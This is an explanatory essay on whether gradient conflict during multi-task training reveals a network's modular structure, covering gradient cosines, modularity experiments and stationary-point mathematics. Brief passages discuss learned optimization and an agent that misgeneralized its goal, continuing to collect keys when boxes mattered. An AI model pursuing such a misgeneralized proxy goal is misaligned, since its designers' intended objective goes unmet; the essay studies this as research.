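# Why gradient interference during training says little about a trained model's internal structure

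## Task gradients, interference and internal structure

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, its weights, to turn inputs into outputs. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce a measure of error called the loss. In multi-task learning, one network learns several tasks and uses some or all of the same weights for every task. Learning one task can help with another. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) cites an early result in which a network learned to recognize doors better when it also learned to recognize doorknobs. Tasks can also interfere with each other, because a change of weights that lowers the error on one task may raise it on another.

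Two tasks can pull a network's weights in opposite directions during training. Whether this conflict is evidence that the trained network keeps the tasks separate depends a good deal on exactly what "conflict" and "separate" mean. The conflict occurs during learning, so it is not itself a description of how the trained network computes. The two might still be linked, because if every shared weight is a compromise, training might end by giving each task its own weights.

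### Conflict between gradients

Take two tasks, A and B, with losses $L_A(\theta)$ and $L_B(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights they share. The task gradient $g_A = \nabla L_A(\theta)$ is the direction in weight space along which A's loss rises fastest, and its length gives the steepness of the rise. Training steps go the opposite way. To compare two task gradients one takes their inner product $g_A \cdot g_B$ (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results) or, to remove the effect of length, the cosine of the angle between them:

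$$\cos\phi = \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_A\|\,\|g_B\|}$$

The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when the cosine is negative. The inner product has the same sign as the cosine, so either can define this directional conflict.

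*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) varied a second task gradually from a copy of the first to its reverse, with the same inputs and opposite targets. Across this range, the gradients went from aligned to antiparallel, and forgetting of the first task went from none to its largest value. Despite this result, the paper calls gradient overlap a "local diagnostic" of conflict, which is well short of a theory of forgetting.

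Gradients can also differ in length, and then there is a conflict of magnitude. Yu and colleagues measure it by

$$\Phi = \frac{2\,\|g_A\|\,\|g_B\|}{\|g_A\|^2 + \|g_B\|^2},$$

which is 1 for equal lengths and falls towards 0 as the lengths diverge. A small example shows how the two sorts of conflict combine. Let $g_A = (1, 0)$ and $g_B = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length 1 and the cosine is −0.6, a marked conflict. Yet their sum, $(0.4, 0.8)$, has an inner product of 0.4 with each of them, so a small step against the sum lowers both losses. Now make B's gradient three times as long. The cosine is still −0.6, but $\Phi$ drops to 0.6 and the sum becomes $(-0.8, 2.4)$, whose inner product with $g_A$ is −0.8. The same joint step now raises A's loss.

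Yu and colleagues write that conflicting gradients are not detrimental on their own. They argue that serious trouble also requires one gradient to be much larger than the other and the loss surface to have high positive curvature, meaning that it bends sharply upwards along the step. The dominant task then improves less, and the other task worsens more, than their gradients suggest.

### What a single step does

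The inner product has a direct meaning for training. Let the network take one small step on task A alone, with step size $\alpha$, so that the new weights are $\theta' = \theta - \alpha g_A$. A first-order Taylor expansion of B's loss around the old weights gives

$$L_B(\theta') \approx L_B(\theta) + g_B \cdot (\theta' - \theta) = L_B(\theta) - \alpha\, g_A \cdot g_B .$$

So the step on A changes B's loss by about $-\alpha$ times the inner product of the two gradients, where $\alpha$ is the step size. With the first pair of gradients above and $\alpha = 0.01$, A's own loss falls by about 0.01 and B's rises by about 0.006. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) derives the expression for single samples and notes that it also holds for tasks or entire data distributions. *Gradient Coordination for Quantifying and Maximizing Knowledge Transference in Multi-Task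 Learning* (2023) uses the same expansion to quantify how far one task's update helps another. Gradient interference refers to one task's updates affecting another task's loss, usually harmfully.

The expansion holds at one setting of the weights and for a short step. Over a longer stretch of training the neglected terms can take over. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, give an exact version. If a network has learned B, and later training on A moves its weights by a total displacement $\delta$, then

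$$\Delta L_B = g_B \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta\|^2\,\bar\kappa_B(\delta),$$

where $\bar\kappa_B(\delta)$ is the curvature of B's loss along the displacement, averaged over the path. A network that has learned B well sits near a minimum of B's loss, where $g_B$ is close to zero. The first term may then be tiny, and curvature can do most of the damage.

In one experiment, researchers trained a language model by reinforcement learning on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its mathematics score fell from 66.49 after the mathematics stage to 59.90 after the question-answering stage. In a separate run on all four domains together, the cosine between the full mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed near zero. Individual modules showed steady conflict, but it averaged out across the whole network.

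Transfer, by contrast, concerns the end of training. It is the difference in final performance on a task between a network that trained on other tasks too and one that trained on that task alone, which Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, write as

$$\mathcal{E}_B(\text{joint}) - \mathcal{E}_B(\text{alone}),$$

with $\mathcal{E}_B$ a measure of performance on unseen examples of B. If the difference is above zero the transfer is positive, and if it is below zero, negative. People also speak of positive transfer when B benefits from coming after A. The inner product takes a new value at every step of a run, whereas transfer has one value per finished comparison. Nor can one get the second by adding up the first, since the joint run and the solo run pass through different weights.

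### Five meanings of internal structure

A trained network's internal structure is which of its parts serve which tasks and what those parts compute. Researchers use the term for at least five different things, and a network can look divided by task on one of them and shared across tasks on another.

The easiest thing to record about training is which weights it changed. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model separately on mathematics, science, logic and code, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers, changed 93% of the parameters by more than $10^{-5}$. Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training strengthens those that earn reward, changed about 20%, and its changes for different tasks were practically orthogonal. These measurements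 only compare the weights before and after training, and a mathematical skill that the model already had may depend largely on weights that neither method changed.

Training on two domains can change mostly different neurons even when both domains activate many of the same ones. Ding and colleagues measured both change and activity for the same four domains. In each layer, they picked the 10% of neurons that training on a domain changed most and the 10% that were most active on that domain. They compared these sets across domains by Jaccard overlap, the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number in either. Two random sets of this size would score about 0.05. The most-changed sets scored below 0.19 for every pair of domains, but the most-active sets for mathematics and question answering scored 0.515, which means that about two-thirds of each set was also in the other.

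A unit can be active during a task without contributing to it, so a third kind of study looks for the components that a task causally needs. These studies usually rely on ablation, which disables or replaces a component's activity to see which behaviour suffers. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, did this with small recurrent networks that had learned eleven cognitive tasks. In networks with the tanh activation function, silencing the units that seemed specialized for one of two unrelated tasks also impaired the other, so much that the score for selective impairment was 0.00. Silencing directions in the joint activity of all units raised the score to 0.47, and either task could then be made to fail while the other still worked.

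In a trained model, a module is a set of units that matters for one group of tasks but little for the others. A circuit is the subset of components that carries out a given task. A computation is unified when one mechanism serves several tasks, so that disabling or changing it affects all of them in the expected way.

Even a successful ablation doesn't show what the component computes. Two maze tasks might both need the same group of units because the units detect walls, or because they compare routes. Finding out which requires reverse engineering. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues did this kind of work in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, on a network that forms plans, which are sequences of actions leading from a start state to a goal.

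Finally, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an experiment on what goal an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening boxes, each of which required a key. There were more boxes than keys during training, but more keys than boxes at test time. The agent competently kept collecting keys, even though most were no longer useful. Its goal became apparent only when its environment changed, and a list of altered weights or active units would hardly have revealed it.

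### From training to structure

People might draw two inferences about a trained network's structure from how its tasks interacted during training. The first is that if the task gradients opposed each other, the network must handle the tasks with separate parts. The second is that if learning one goal helped with another (positive transfer), the network must pursue both through a common disposition to seek the same intermediate condition, such as resources.

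Engineers mostly regard conflict between task gradients as an obstacle. Yu and colleagues remove from each gradient the component that opposes the other before they apply the update. But some papers interpret gradient alignment in terms of mechanism. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026), a paper on predicting molecular properties, takes a positive cosine between gradients to indicate "shared mechanisms" and a negative one to indicate "competing demands". It requires both gradients to come from the same molecules, because otherwise their alignment reflects the chemistry of the two datasets.

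The idea of a link between task conflict and separate parts predates current networks. In *Modularity in a Connectionist Model of Morphology Acquisition*, a network had to identify both the root and the inflection of a word. The two tasks made conflicting demands on its short-term memory, so separate hidden layers were expected to help. They did reduce interference, but the modeller had built the separation in. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) proposes to get a similar result through training. It adds an objective, absent from ordinary training, that favours large inner products between gradients. This should encourage the network to share weights where gradients align and keep them separate where they oppose.

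Both inferences matter especially for agents trained on many goals. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* presents a method by which an agent learns from each step of its experience with respect to every goal simultaneously. Each goal is then a task with its own gradient, so the definitions above apply. Such an agent might contain a goal-general optimizer, meaning a single search or planning process that can be directed at different goals, or it might contain a collection of habits, each tied to its own goal. The difference matters because changing a single optimizer would alter the agent's behavior under every goal, perhaps including goals absent from training. Someone who took conflict between goals as proof of division would rule out such an optimizer too early, and someone who took transfer as proof of shared drives would credit the agent with dispositions it may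 not have.

A model's behaviour alone does not show whether it contains a general-purpose planner. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) count a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because it does no search. In the LessWrong post *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, johnswentworth (2022) adds that such a search process is retargetable, meaning it can take any goal from a wide class and return a plan for it, as a route-finder does for any start and destination. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to generalize across multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment,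 but an agent can have such a model without having one planner that uses it for every goal.

Hubinger and colleagues offer a reason to expect internal search when training is diverse. Suppose that an environment has $N$ instances, each of which needs a policy of its own. Training has a total optimization effort $P$ to spend and must spread it over all $N$, while a search inside the network can devote its whole effort $x$ to the instance at hand. If building that search costs training $f(x)$, each instance receives

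$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x,$$

and as $N$ grows the second term comes to dominate. They call this a toy model with many questionable simplifying assumptions.

In a preliminary search for a retargetable planner, *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* trained an agent of about five million weights in a Minecraft-like game, then fine-tuned copies of it on single goals such as hunting cows. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights from a copy into the original agent made it as good at that goal as the copy. But the weights were tied to particular goals, and the search found no common set that could be aimed at an arbitrary goal.

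There are three broad views of what training can reveal about a network's internal structure. On the first, gradient conflict is a sign of a divided network. On the second, conflict describes the path of learning and has little bearing on the structure that results. On the third, training history does reveal structure, but only if one measures something other than the sign of the inner product between task gradients. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) work in the spirit of the third view, using what they call a developmental perspective. They trained maze agents on one or two goals in sequence and used the sequence to predict what the agents would pursue in mazes unlike the ones they were trained on.

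## The view that conflict reveals a divided network

At its strongest, the case for reading gradient conflict as a sign of a divided network has three steps:

1. Conflict shows that the tasks require different things of the same weights.
2. Training relieves that pressure by giving the tasks separate parts.
3. Conflict that persists therefore predicts modules, and it counts against a single goal-general optimizer behind all of an agent's goals.

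The last step is an inference from the other two, so it can be no stronger than they are.

A toy network makes the reasoning concrete. Let its whole output be one weight $w$, and let task A have its lowest loss at an output of 1 and task B at an output of −1:

$$L_A = (w-1)^2, \qquad L_B = (w+1)^2 .$$

For any $w$ between −1 and 1 the two gradients have opposite signs. Joint training settles at $w = 0$, where each loss is 1 and neither can fall without the other rising. If the network is given a cue that marks the current task and two weights, so that its output is $w_A$ on task A and $w_B$ on task B, both losses can reach zero. "Pressure" to divide means only that a divided network has a lower total loss and that training moves towards lower loss.

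In the same example, once the network is divided, A's gradient is zero on $w_B$ and B's is zero on $w_A$, so their inner product is always zero and the tasks no longer conflict. Conflict that remains late in training would therefore suggest that the tasks still share the weights where it occurs, which is close to the opposite of the intended conclusion. A defender of the view has to argue either that conflict drives the division early in training and then fades, or that it persists in some layers while others divide.

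The cue could instead multiply a single weight, so that the output is $w$ on task A and $-w$ on task B. Both losses are then $(w-1)^2$, so the two gradients are identical and one weight can fit both tasks perfectly. A network can therefore resolve conflict either with separate parts or with a shared part that takes the task as an input. Which of these a real network learns is an empirical question.

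### What conflict shows about the tasks

The most direct evidence that gradients carry information about tasks comes from chemistry. In a 2026 workshop paper, *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, Jasper Zhang and Bryan Cheng trained networks to predict many properties of a molecule at once. Each network had a shared encoder, which turns the molecule into a list of numbers, and a small output network for each property. Every ten steps, they computed the cosine between each pair of tasks' gradients with respect to the encoder's weights, and averaged these values over the last fifth of training. They compared the averages with the correlations between the labels, which measure how closely two properties vary together across molecules.

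The datasets covered 105 tasks and 949 task pairs. The correlation between gradient similarity and label correlation ranged from 0.61, for a mix of toxicity tests and measures of how the body handles a drug, to 0.94, for the recorded side effects of 1,427 marketed drugs. When Zhang and Cheng split a dataset so that its tasks shared fewer and fewer molecules, the correlation fell from 0.79 at full overlap to 0.53 at 40% and 0.25 at 30%. They put the threshold near 30% overlap. Most standard benchmarks are well below that, with a median overlap of 7.8%.

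Gradient similarity also correlated with the gain from joint training. For each of 66 pairs of toxicity tests, they trained networks on each task alone and on both together, and found a correlation of 0.71. Pairs with a cosine above 0.05 gained 2.3% on average, while pairs below 0.02 lost 1.8%. The trend did not hold for every pair, since 31% of the low-similarity pairs still did better when trained together.

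These results are good evidence that gradients reflect how tasks are related, but they provide much less evidence about networks. The yardstick, label correlation, is a property of the data that anyone could compute before training a network, and Zhang and Cheng did not examine any network's internals.

Some of the agreement may also be built in. With the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, the gradient for task $k$ on one molecule is $(p_k - y_k)\nabla f_k$, where $y_k$ is the label (0 or 1), $p_k$ the predicted probability and $f_k$ the score behind that probability. For two tasks on the same molecule,

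$$g_A \cdot g_B = (p_A - y_A)(p_B - y_B)\;\nabla f_A \cdot \nabla f_B .$$

If the labels tend to agree, the two errors tend to have the same sign, which pushes the product towards positive values. The way the network shares its weights affects the product only through the last factor. Zhang and Cheng acknowledge a risk of circularity, because they compute gradients and label correlations from the same data. To check for this, they built artificial tasks from ten hidden features, so they knew in advance how similar the tasks were, and found a correlation of 0.63 between that similarity and gradient similarity. This addresses the concern fairly well, but it is again a finding about tasks.

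Most of these data also contain little conflict. In the toxicity datasets, 97% of pairs had positive gradient similarity. Among the side effects, the most opposed pair, congenital disorders and infections, had a cosine of −0.023. Most of the evidence therefore compares weakly aligned pairs with nearly independent ones. The main exception is a panel of 21 kinases, which are enzymes that many drugs target. A compound designed to block one kinase often does not block related ones, and 53% of the pairs had negatively correlated labels. Gradient similarity tracked label correlation there too, with a correlation of 0.67.

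Whether two tasks conflict depends on how a particular network represents them, as well as on the tasks themselves. Three kinds of encoder that learned their own representation of a molecule gave similar patterns of alignment (correlations of 0.71 to 0.81), but these patterns correlated less strongly (0.38 to 0.46) with those from a network that received a fixed chemical fingerprint. The toy tasks similarly conflicted or agreed depending on how the network used its cue.

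### Networks that divided on their own

Even when two tasks make different demands, the network may not develop different parts for them. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023) distinguishes task modularity, which breaks an objective into sub-objectives, from model modularity, which breaks the solution into sub-solutions. Showing that the first leads to the second requires examples of networks that started out uniform and divided during training. Two older experiments, both inspired by questions about the brain, found such networks.

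Xiao-Jing Wang's group at New York University started from the intuition that a brain has to specialize to do many tasks and so will have multiple areas, as Guangyu Robert Yang, a former graduate student in the group, recalls in the Simons Foundation's *Multitasking Neural Networks Balance Specialization With Flexibility* (2019). The group trained recurrent networks, whose units feed their activity back to one another over time, on 20 cognitive tasks at once. Some tasks required the network to remember a direction, and others required it to respond away from a stimulus or choose the stronger of two stimuli. An input cue marked the current task.

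Yang and his colleagues measured how much the activity of each of a network's 256 units varied with the stimulus in each task. The units fell into about 15 clusters, each active mainly in one subset of the tasks. Silencing the clusters one at a time confirmed that some mattered for particular families of tasks. One cluster, for instance, was specialized for responding away from the stimulus.

The clusters mostly corresponded to processes that several tasks share, not to single tasks, so they support the view less well than they first seem to. Two of the tasks presented the same two sensory channels but had opposed requirements, because the network had to use the channel in one task that it had to ignore in the other. One group of units formed for each channel, and silencing it ruined performance only on the task that relied on that channel. But a third group served both tasks, and silencing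 it impaired performance on every decision task tested. The network had separate units for selecting each input and shared units for making the decision.

Nor did all networks divide. The group trained 256 networks on the same 20 tasks with different design choices, and the activation function, which sets how a unit's output depends on its input, made the most difference. With functions that have no upper limit, more than 80% of networks developed over five clusters. With functions that level off, about 80% ended up with two, the fewest that the clustering method allowed. If conflict between the tasks produces modules, then the activation function must somehow alter the conflict or the response to it, and the experiment gives no sign of which. (Counting clusters may also understate the division. Saha and colleagues' tanh networks looked shared unit by unit, yet the tasks came apart along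 directions in the units' joint activity.)

A further result is evidence against the idea that avoiding interference means keeping tasks apart. The group also trained networks on the tasks in sequence, using a technique meant to prevent interference by limiting changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. The units in these networks were more mixed than in the earlier networks, and most of those active in the two channel-selection tasks took part in both about equally.

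*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes a case that fits the view better. It analysed 20 networks, each trained on five kinds of choice. Four of the tasks used largely overlapping patterns of activity. The fifth presented its options one after another, so the network had to hold the earlier option in memory, and activity during this task occupied directions nearly orthogonal to those used in the other four. The separation reflected a real difference in the computation required, but it does not establish that the gradients were opposed, because a task can need an extra computation without its gradient conflicting with the others on any shared weight.

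The other experiment concerns faces and objects, which the human brain processes in partly separate regions. In *Why Are Face and Object Processing Segregated in the Human Brain?*, Dobs, Kell and colleagues (2019) first trained one image-recognition network on 1,000 people's faces and another on 600 categories of object. The features each network learned were much less useful for the other task. A simple classifier using the face network's features identified new object categories 50% of the time, compared with 88% using the object network's features.

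They then trained networks on both tasks and varied how many layers the tasks shared before the network branched. On the view under discussion, sharing everything should have been costly, but it cost very little:

| Task | Separate networks | One fully shared network |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 94.60% | 93.99% |
| Objects | 57.22% | 55.37% |

Dobs and colleagues saw two possible explanations. Either a common pool of features is good enough for both tasks, or the shared network had developed a hidden specialization. Their later work supported specialization. *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) reports that networks trained on both tasks segregated faces from objects, and that other visual categories showed the same tendency to varying degrees. The early stages remained general, while the last ones relied on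 face-specific components. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, concludes in MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* that the brain has a separate system for faces "because that is what an optimized solution looks like".

This is the strongest evidence that training can produce modules without any instruction to do so, but its bearing on conflict is less clear. Perhaps faces and objects competed for the same weights early on, the network divided, and the division is why sharing a network reduced accuracy so little. Or perhaps they never competed much, and the division arose because different features are useful for different images. Either history would produce a similar network. Records of the task gradients during training could distinguish the two, but neither Yang's group nor Dobs and her colleagues compared task gradients. They studied accuracy, activity and the effects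 of damage.

Measuring gradients might not have settled the matter. The face and object images came from different datasets, so the two tasks shared no inputs, and Zhang and Cheng argue that in such cases gradient similarity does not show how the tasks are related. They tested their threshold only on molecules and expect that it may differ elsewhere. Still, the best evidence about gradients does not apply to the best example of a network dividing spontaneously.

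*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* cites work showing that single-lesion experiments can mislead researchers about causes, even when they find a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one function and damage to another part impairs a different one. This is less of a concern for artificial networks, where researchers can silence any combination of units and measure activity at the same time. Both experiments also used networks that are small by current standards, so claims about modules in large language models need separate evidence.

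### Separation that designers impose

Engineers sometimes respond to conflict by separating the tasks. *Recon* (2023) describes a method that measures gradient conflict in each shared layer and gives each task its own version of the layers where conflict is severe. This made severe conflict much rarer and improved the performance of existing multi-task methods, with a moderate increase in the number of parameters.

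This confirms that separate weights relieve conflict, as in the toy network, but it does not show that ordinary training would have created them. If anything, it suggests the reverse, because *Recon* selects layers where training had left severe conflict. A defender could reasonably reply that those layers lacked the spare capacity to divide, and that the extra parameters supplied it. But then the view predicts modules only where layers have enough capacity, and observing the conflict alone would not show whether they do.

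A 2026 argument goes further and recommends training in isolation. Gong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Brain-0*, built a model that answers questions about spatial layouts, driving, drone footage and tasks for robots. To explain why joint training on such domains can fail, they bound what one joint step does to the loss on domain $i$. Let $\lambda_j$ be the weight of domain $j$ in the training mix, $\eta$ the step size and $M$ a limit on how sharply the loss surface curves. Then

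$$L_i(\theta^+) \le L_i(\theta) - \eta\Big(\lambda_i\|g_i\|^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\lambda_j\, g_i\cdot g_j\Big) + \frac{M\eta^2}{2}\Big\|\sum_j \lambda_j g_j\Big\|^2 .$$

This extends the single-step expansion for two tasks to any number of domains. If the sum inside the large brackets stays negative throughout training, performance on domain $i$ may stall or get worse. Training a separate expert on each domain removes the sum.

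Accordingly, Gong and colleagues first trained a spatial model, then trained driving and drone experts from it independently. They merged these models into one and finally trained the result on robot tasks. With the same total training budget, they compared this procedure with joint training and with training on one domain after another. The scores are averages over several benchmarks:

| Training | Spatial | Driving | Drones | Robots |
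|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate expert for each domain | 72.5 | 72.6 | 54.3 | 58.1 |
| All domains jointly | 68.0 | 65.3 | 45.7 | 56.8 |
| One domain after another | 67.6 | 70.1 | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| Experts merged, then robot training | 78.5 | 72.0 | 50.9 | 59.7 |

Joint training did worse than the experts in every domain. Gradient conflict may be the reason, but the comparison is of benchmark scores, not measured gradients. Uneven training data may also explain the gap, since drone footage made up a relatively small share of the data and joint training lost the most there.

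Merging the experts produced a single set of weights without any further training data. Before the robot training, the best merged model scored 76.7 on spatial tasks and 72.9 on driving, both above the experts, and 52.6 on drones, a little below. Even a plain average of the experts' weights scored 71.6, 66.6 and 48.0, compared with 51.6, 47.0 and 37.8 for the model they had started from. Whatever went wrong in joint training, the finished model did not need separate weights for each domain. It might still contain separate circuits within those weights, but the conflict during training does not show that it does.

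### From modules to a single optimizer

Even if lasting conflict did predict modules, its relevance to a goal-general optimizer would depend on which parts of the network had divided. A game-playing agent could have one set of units that recognizes keys, another that recognizes cows, and a single search process that plans a route to whichever of them the current goal specifies. Its goals might conflict heavily in the recognition layers but still share the entire search process.

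The New York networks had a modest version of this arrangement, with a shared decision mechanism behind two divided channels. They could also be partly redirected. Without further training, a network could respond away from a remembered stimulus when its input was the cue for responding away, plus the cue for a delayed response, minus the cue for an immediate one. Networks that had learned related tasks could learn a new one by changing only the cue's connections. This did not extend to every family of tasks, and none of it amounts to planning, but it shows that clusters and a common, redirectable mechanism can exist in the same network.

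The argument is stronger when it concerns conflict in particular weights. If one planner served every goal, improving it for one goal should often help with the others, so the gradients on its weights should mostly align. Persistent opposition in those weights would count against a single planner, but finding which weights do the planning requires examining the network itself. Even then, a single shared planner could still produce the opposition, because different goals can require it to look further ahead or accept more risk. Training would then lead to a compromise, as it did in the toy network at $w = 0$, where the task gradients remained opposed.

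## The view that conflict describes the path of learning and not its result

On the opposing view, gradient conflict describes one point on the path that training takes through weight space. It determines, to first order, how the next small step on one task changes the loss on another, but it does not determine how the finished network will divide its work. Five arguments support this view. Most are short pieces of mathematics, and several use results that researchers proved for other purposes, such as explaining why trained networks do well on new data. Each argument also has a limit, and these limits show what can still be learned from conflict.

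### Conflict presupposes shared weights

In the toy network with a separate weight for each task, the task gradients could not conflict. The same holds for any tasks that use disjoint weights, because the inner product is a sum with one term for each weight:

$$g_A \cdot g_B = \sum_i \frac{\partial L_A}{\partial \theta_i}\,\frac{\partial L_B}{\partial \theta_i} .$$

A weight contributes to the inner product of two tasks' gradients only if a slight change to it would alter both losses. A negative inner product therefore proves that both tasks depend on some of the same weights at that moment, not that they use separate ones. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* points out that two examples have the most potential to help or harm each other when they use all the same weights.

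The size of the cosine even puts a lower limit on the sharing. Let $s_A$ be the fraction of A's squared gradient length that falls on weights to which B's loss is also sensitive, and define $s_B$ in the same way. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$|\cos\phi| \le \sqrt{s_A s_B} .$$

Neither fraction can exceed 1, so a cosine of −0.6 means that at least 36% of each task's squared gradient lies on weights that also matter to the other task.

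All this concerns the weights, not what the network computes with them. Two tasks might share an early layer that detects edges but use different computations after it. B's loss might also be sensitive to A's units only because a stray connection carries their activity into B's output, and further training may remove that defect. Conversely, a zero inner product between two tasks' gradients doesn't show that the tasks use separate weights. The gradients $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have an inner product of zero although both tasks depend on both weights. A task that the network already performs perfectly also has a zero gradient everywhere, including on the weights it needs.

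### Opposition where training settles

Joint training lowers the sum of the task losses. If it reaches a stationary point, the gradient of that sum is zero. With two tasks, this means $g_A + g_B = 0$, so $g_A = -g_B$. Unless both gradients are zero, they point in opposite directions and their cosine is −1. The one-weight network with targets of 1 and −1 ended in this state, with gradients of −2 and 2 at $w = 0$.

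With $K$ tasks, expanding the squared length of the summed gradient gives

$$0 = \Big\|\sum_k g_k\Big\|^2 = \sum_k \|g_k\|^2 + 2\sum_{j<k} g_j \cdot g_k .$$

The squared lengths cannot be negative, so if any gradient is nonzero, the inner products must have a negative sum, and at least one pair of tasks conflicts. If all the gradients have the same length, the average cosine between pairs is $-1/(K-1)$, which is −0.5 for three tasks but only about −0.05 for twenty. Conflict at the end of training therefore looks milder in a network with many tasks purely because of the arithmetic.

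This calculation does not depend on how the network is organized internally. If each task has its own weights, the task gradients can sum to zero only when each one is zero. Any other network that converges with nonzero task gradients will show conflict, whether its shared weights form a single planner or make a few minor adjustments.

Even methods designed to reduce conflict can end at points where the task gradients conflict. Liu and colleagues call a point Pareto-stationary if some weighted average of the task gradients, with no negative weights, is zero there. They note that the projection method of Yu and colleagues can converge to any such point. If there are two tasks and neither gradient is zero, the gradients there are exactly opposed, so removing the opposing component from each leaves no update. Liu and colleagues' own method searches near the average gradient for the update that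 most helps the worst-served task. They prove that, for smooth losses and a small enough step, it converges to a stationary point of the average loss. The task gradients still conflict at that point unless the network fits every task there.

The argument has three exceptions, and more than one may apply to large networks. In the simplest, the network fits every task perfectly, so all the gradients are zero and the cosine between them is undefined.

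Weight decay, a penalty $\gamma\|\theta\|^2$ on large weights, is another. At a stationary point, the task gradients must balance the penalty's gradient, so they add up to $-2\gamma\theta$ instead of zero and can point in the same direction. For example, if both tasks have the loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, training settles at $w \approx 0.91$, where each task gradient is about −0.09 and the penalty's gradient is about 0.18.

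In *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022) prove a result that is a bigger problem for the argument. If multiplying some of the weights by any positive number leaves the output unchanged, a loss with weight decay has no stationary point unless those weights are zero. The gradient of the original loss is perpendicular to these weights, while the gradient of the weight decay penalty lies along them, so the two can't cancel. Networks with normalization layers, which rescale activity to a standard size, contain such weights, and most large image and language models have these layers.

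The last exception is training that never reaches a stationary point, either because someone stops it early or because it cannot settle. In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a large image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Whenever they held the step size constant, the loss levelled off while the size of the gradient stayed roughly the same. Smaller steps left a larger gradient, and even 300 passes through the data did not bring it to zero. A language model behaved similarly, but on CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, the gradient could reach zero. Proofs that training reaches a stationary point usually assume a limit on how sharply the loss surface curves. In *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) found that such assumptions did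 not reliably capture how training methods perform in practice.

These results weaken the argument less than one might expect, because conflict does not require a stationary point. Rearranging the expansion for two tasks gives

$$g_A \cdot g_B = \tfrac12\big(\|g_A + g_B\|^2 - \|g_A\|^2 - \|g_B\|^2\big),$$

so two gradients of length 1 conflict as soon as their sum is shorter than about 1.41. A good deal of cancellation is enough.

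A version of the argument also applies to training that never settles. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, gradient descent with too large a step cycled among a few points throughout the run. Over $T$ steps of size $\alpha$, the average of the summed gradient is $(\theta_0 - \theta_T)/(\alpha T)$, because each step moves the weights by $-\alpha$ times that gradient. If the weights stay within a bounded region, this average goes to zero as $T$ grows. The two task gradients, each averaged over a long stretch, must then either be small or nearly cancel. This holds for plain gradient descent without weight decay, and it does not determine the cosine between the two gradients at any single step.

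Measurements are needed to tell whether task gradients cancel in practice. Zhang and colleagues tracked the gradient of the whole loss, which does not show how much the gradients of the separate tasks cancel one another.

### Conflict that ends in a shared weight

A defender of the divided-network view could accept all of this and still expect lasting conflict to drive the tasks apart eventually. A network of three weights provides a counterexample. It has one shared weight $w$ and two output weights, or heads, $v_1$ and $v_2$. Its output on task $k$ is $f_k = v_k w x$. The input $x$ and both targets are 1, and the loss is half the squared error:

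$$L_k = \tfrac12 (v_k w - 1)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L_k}{\partial w} = (v_k w - 1)\,v_k .$$

If training starts at $w = 1$, $v_1 = 0.5$ and $v_2 = 2$, the outputs are 0.5 and 2, one too low and the other too high, and the gradients on $w$ are −0.25 and 2. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, $w$ at first falls at a rate of 1.75 while $v_1$ rises at a rate of only 0.5. The conflict therefore harms task 1 by pushing its output further below its target.

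Even so, training ends with the network fitting both tasks through $w$. The total loss starts at $0.125 + 0.5 = 0.625$, while any network with $w = 0$ outputs zero on both tasks and has a total loss of 1. Gradient flow never increases the loss, so $w$ can never reach zero and stays positive. The gradient on each head is $(v_k w - 1)w$, which is zero for positive $w$ only if $v_k w = 1$. Training can therefore stop only where the network gets both tasks exactly right.

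A theorem settles which of these places it reaches. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, prove that gradient flow preserves a quantity at every hidden unit of a large class of networks: the squared length of the weights coming in minus the squared length of the weights going out. Here that quantity is

$$w^2 - v_1^2 - v_2^2 = 1 - 0.25 - 4 = -3.25 .$$

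This also keeps the weights from growing without limit and $w$ from approaching zero. At the end both heads equal $1/w$, so $w^2 - 2/w^2 = -3.25$, which gives $w \approx 0.73$ and heads of about 1.37.

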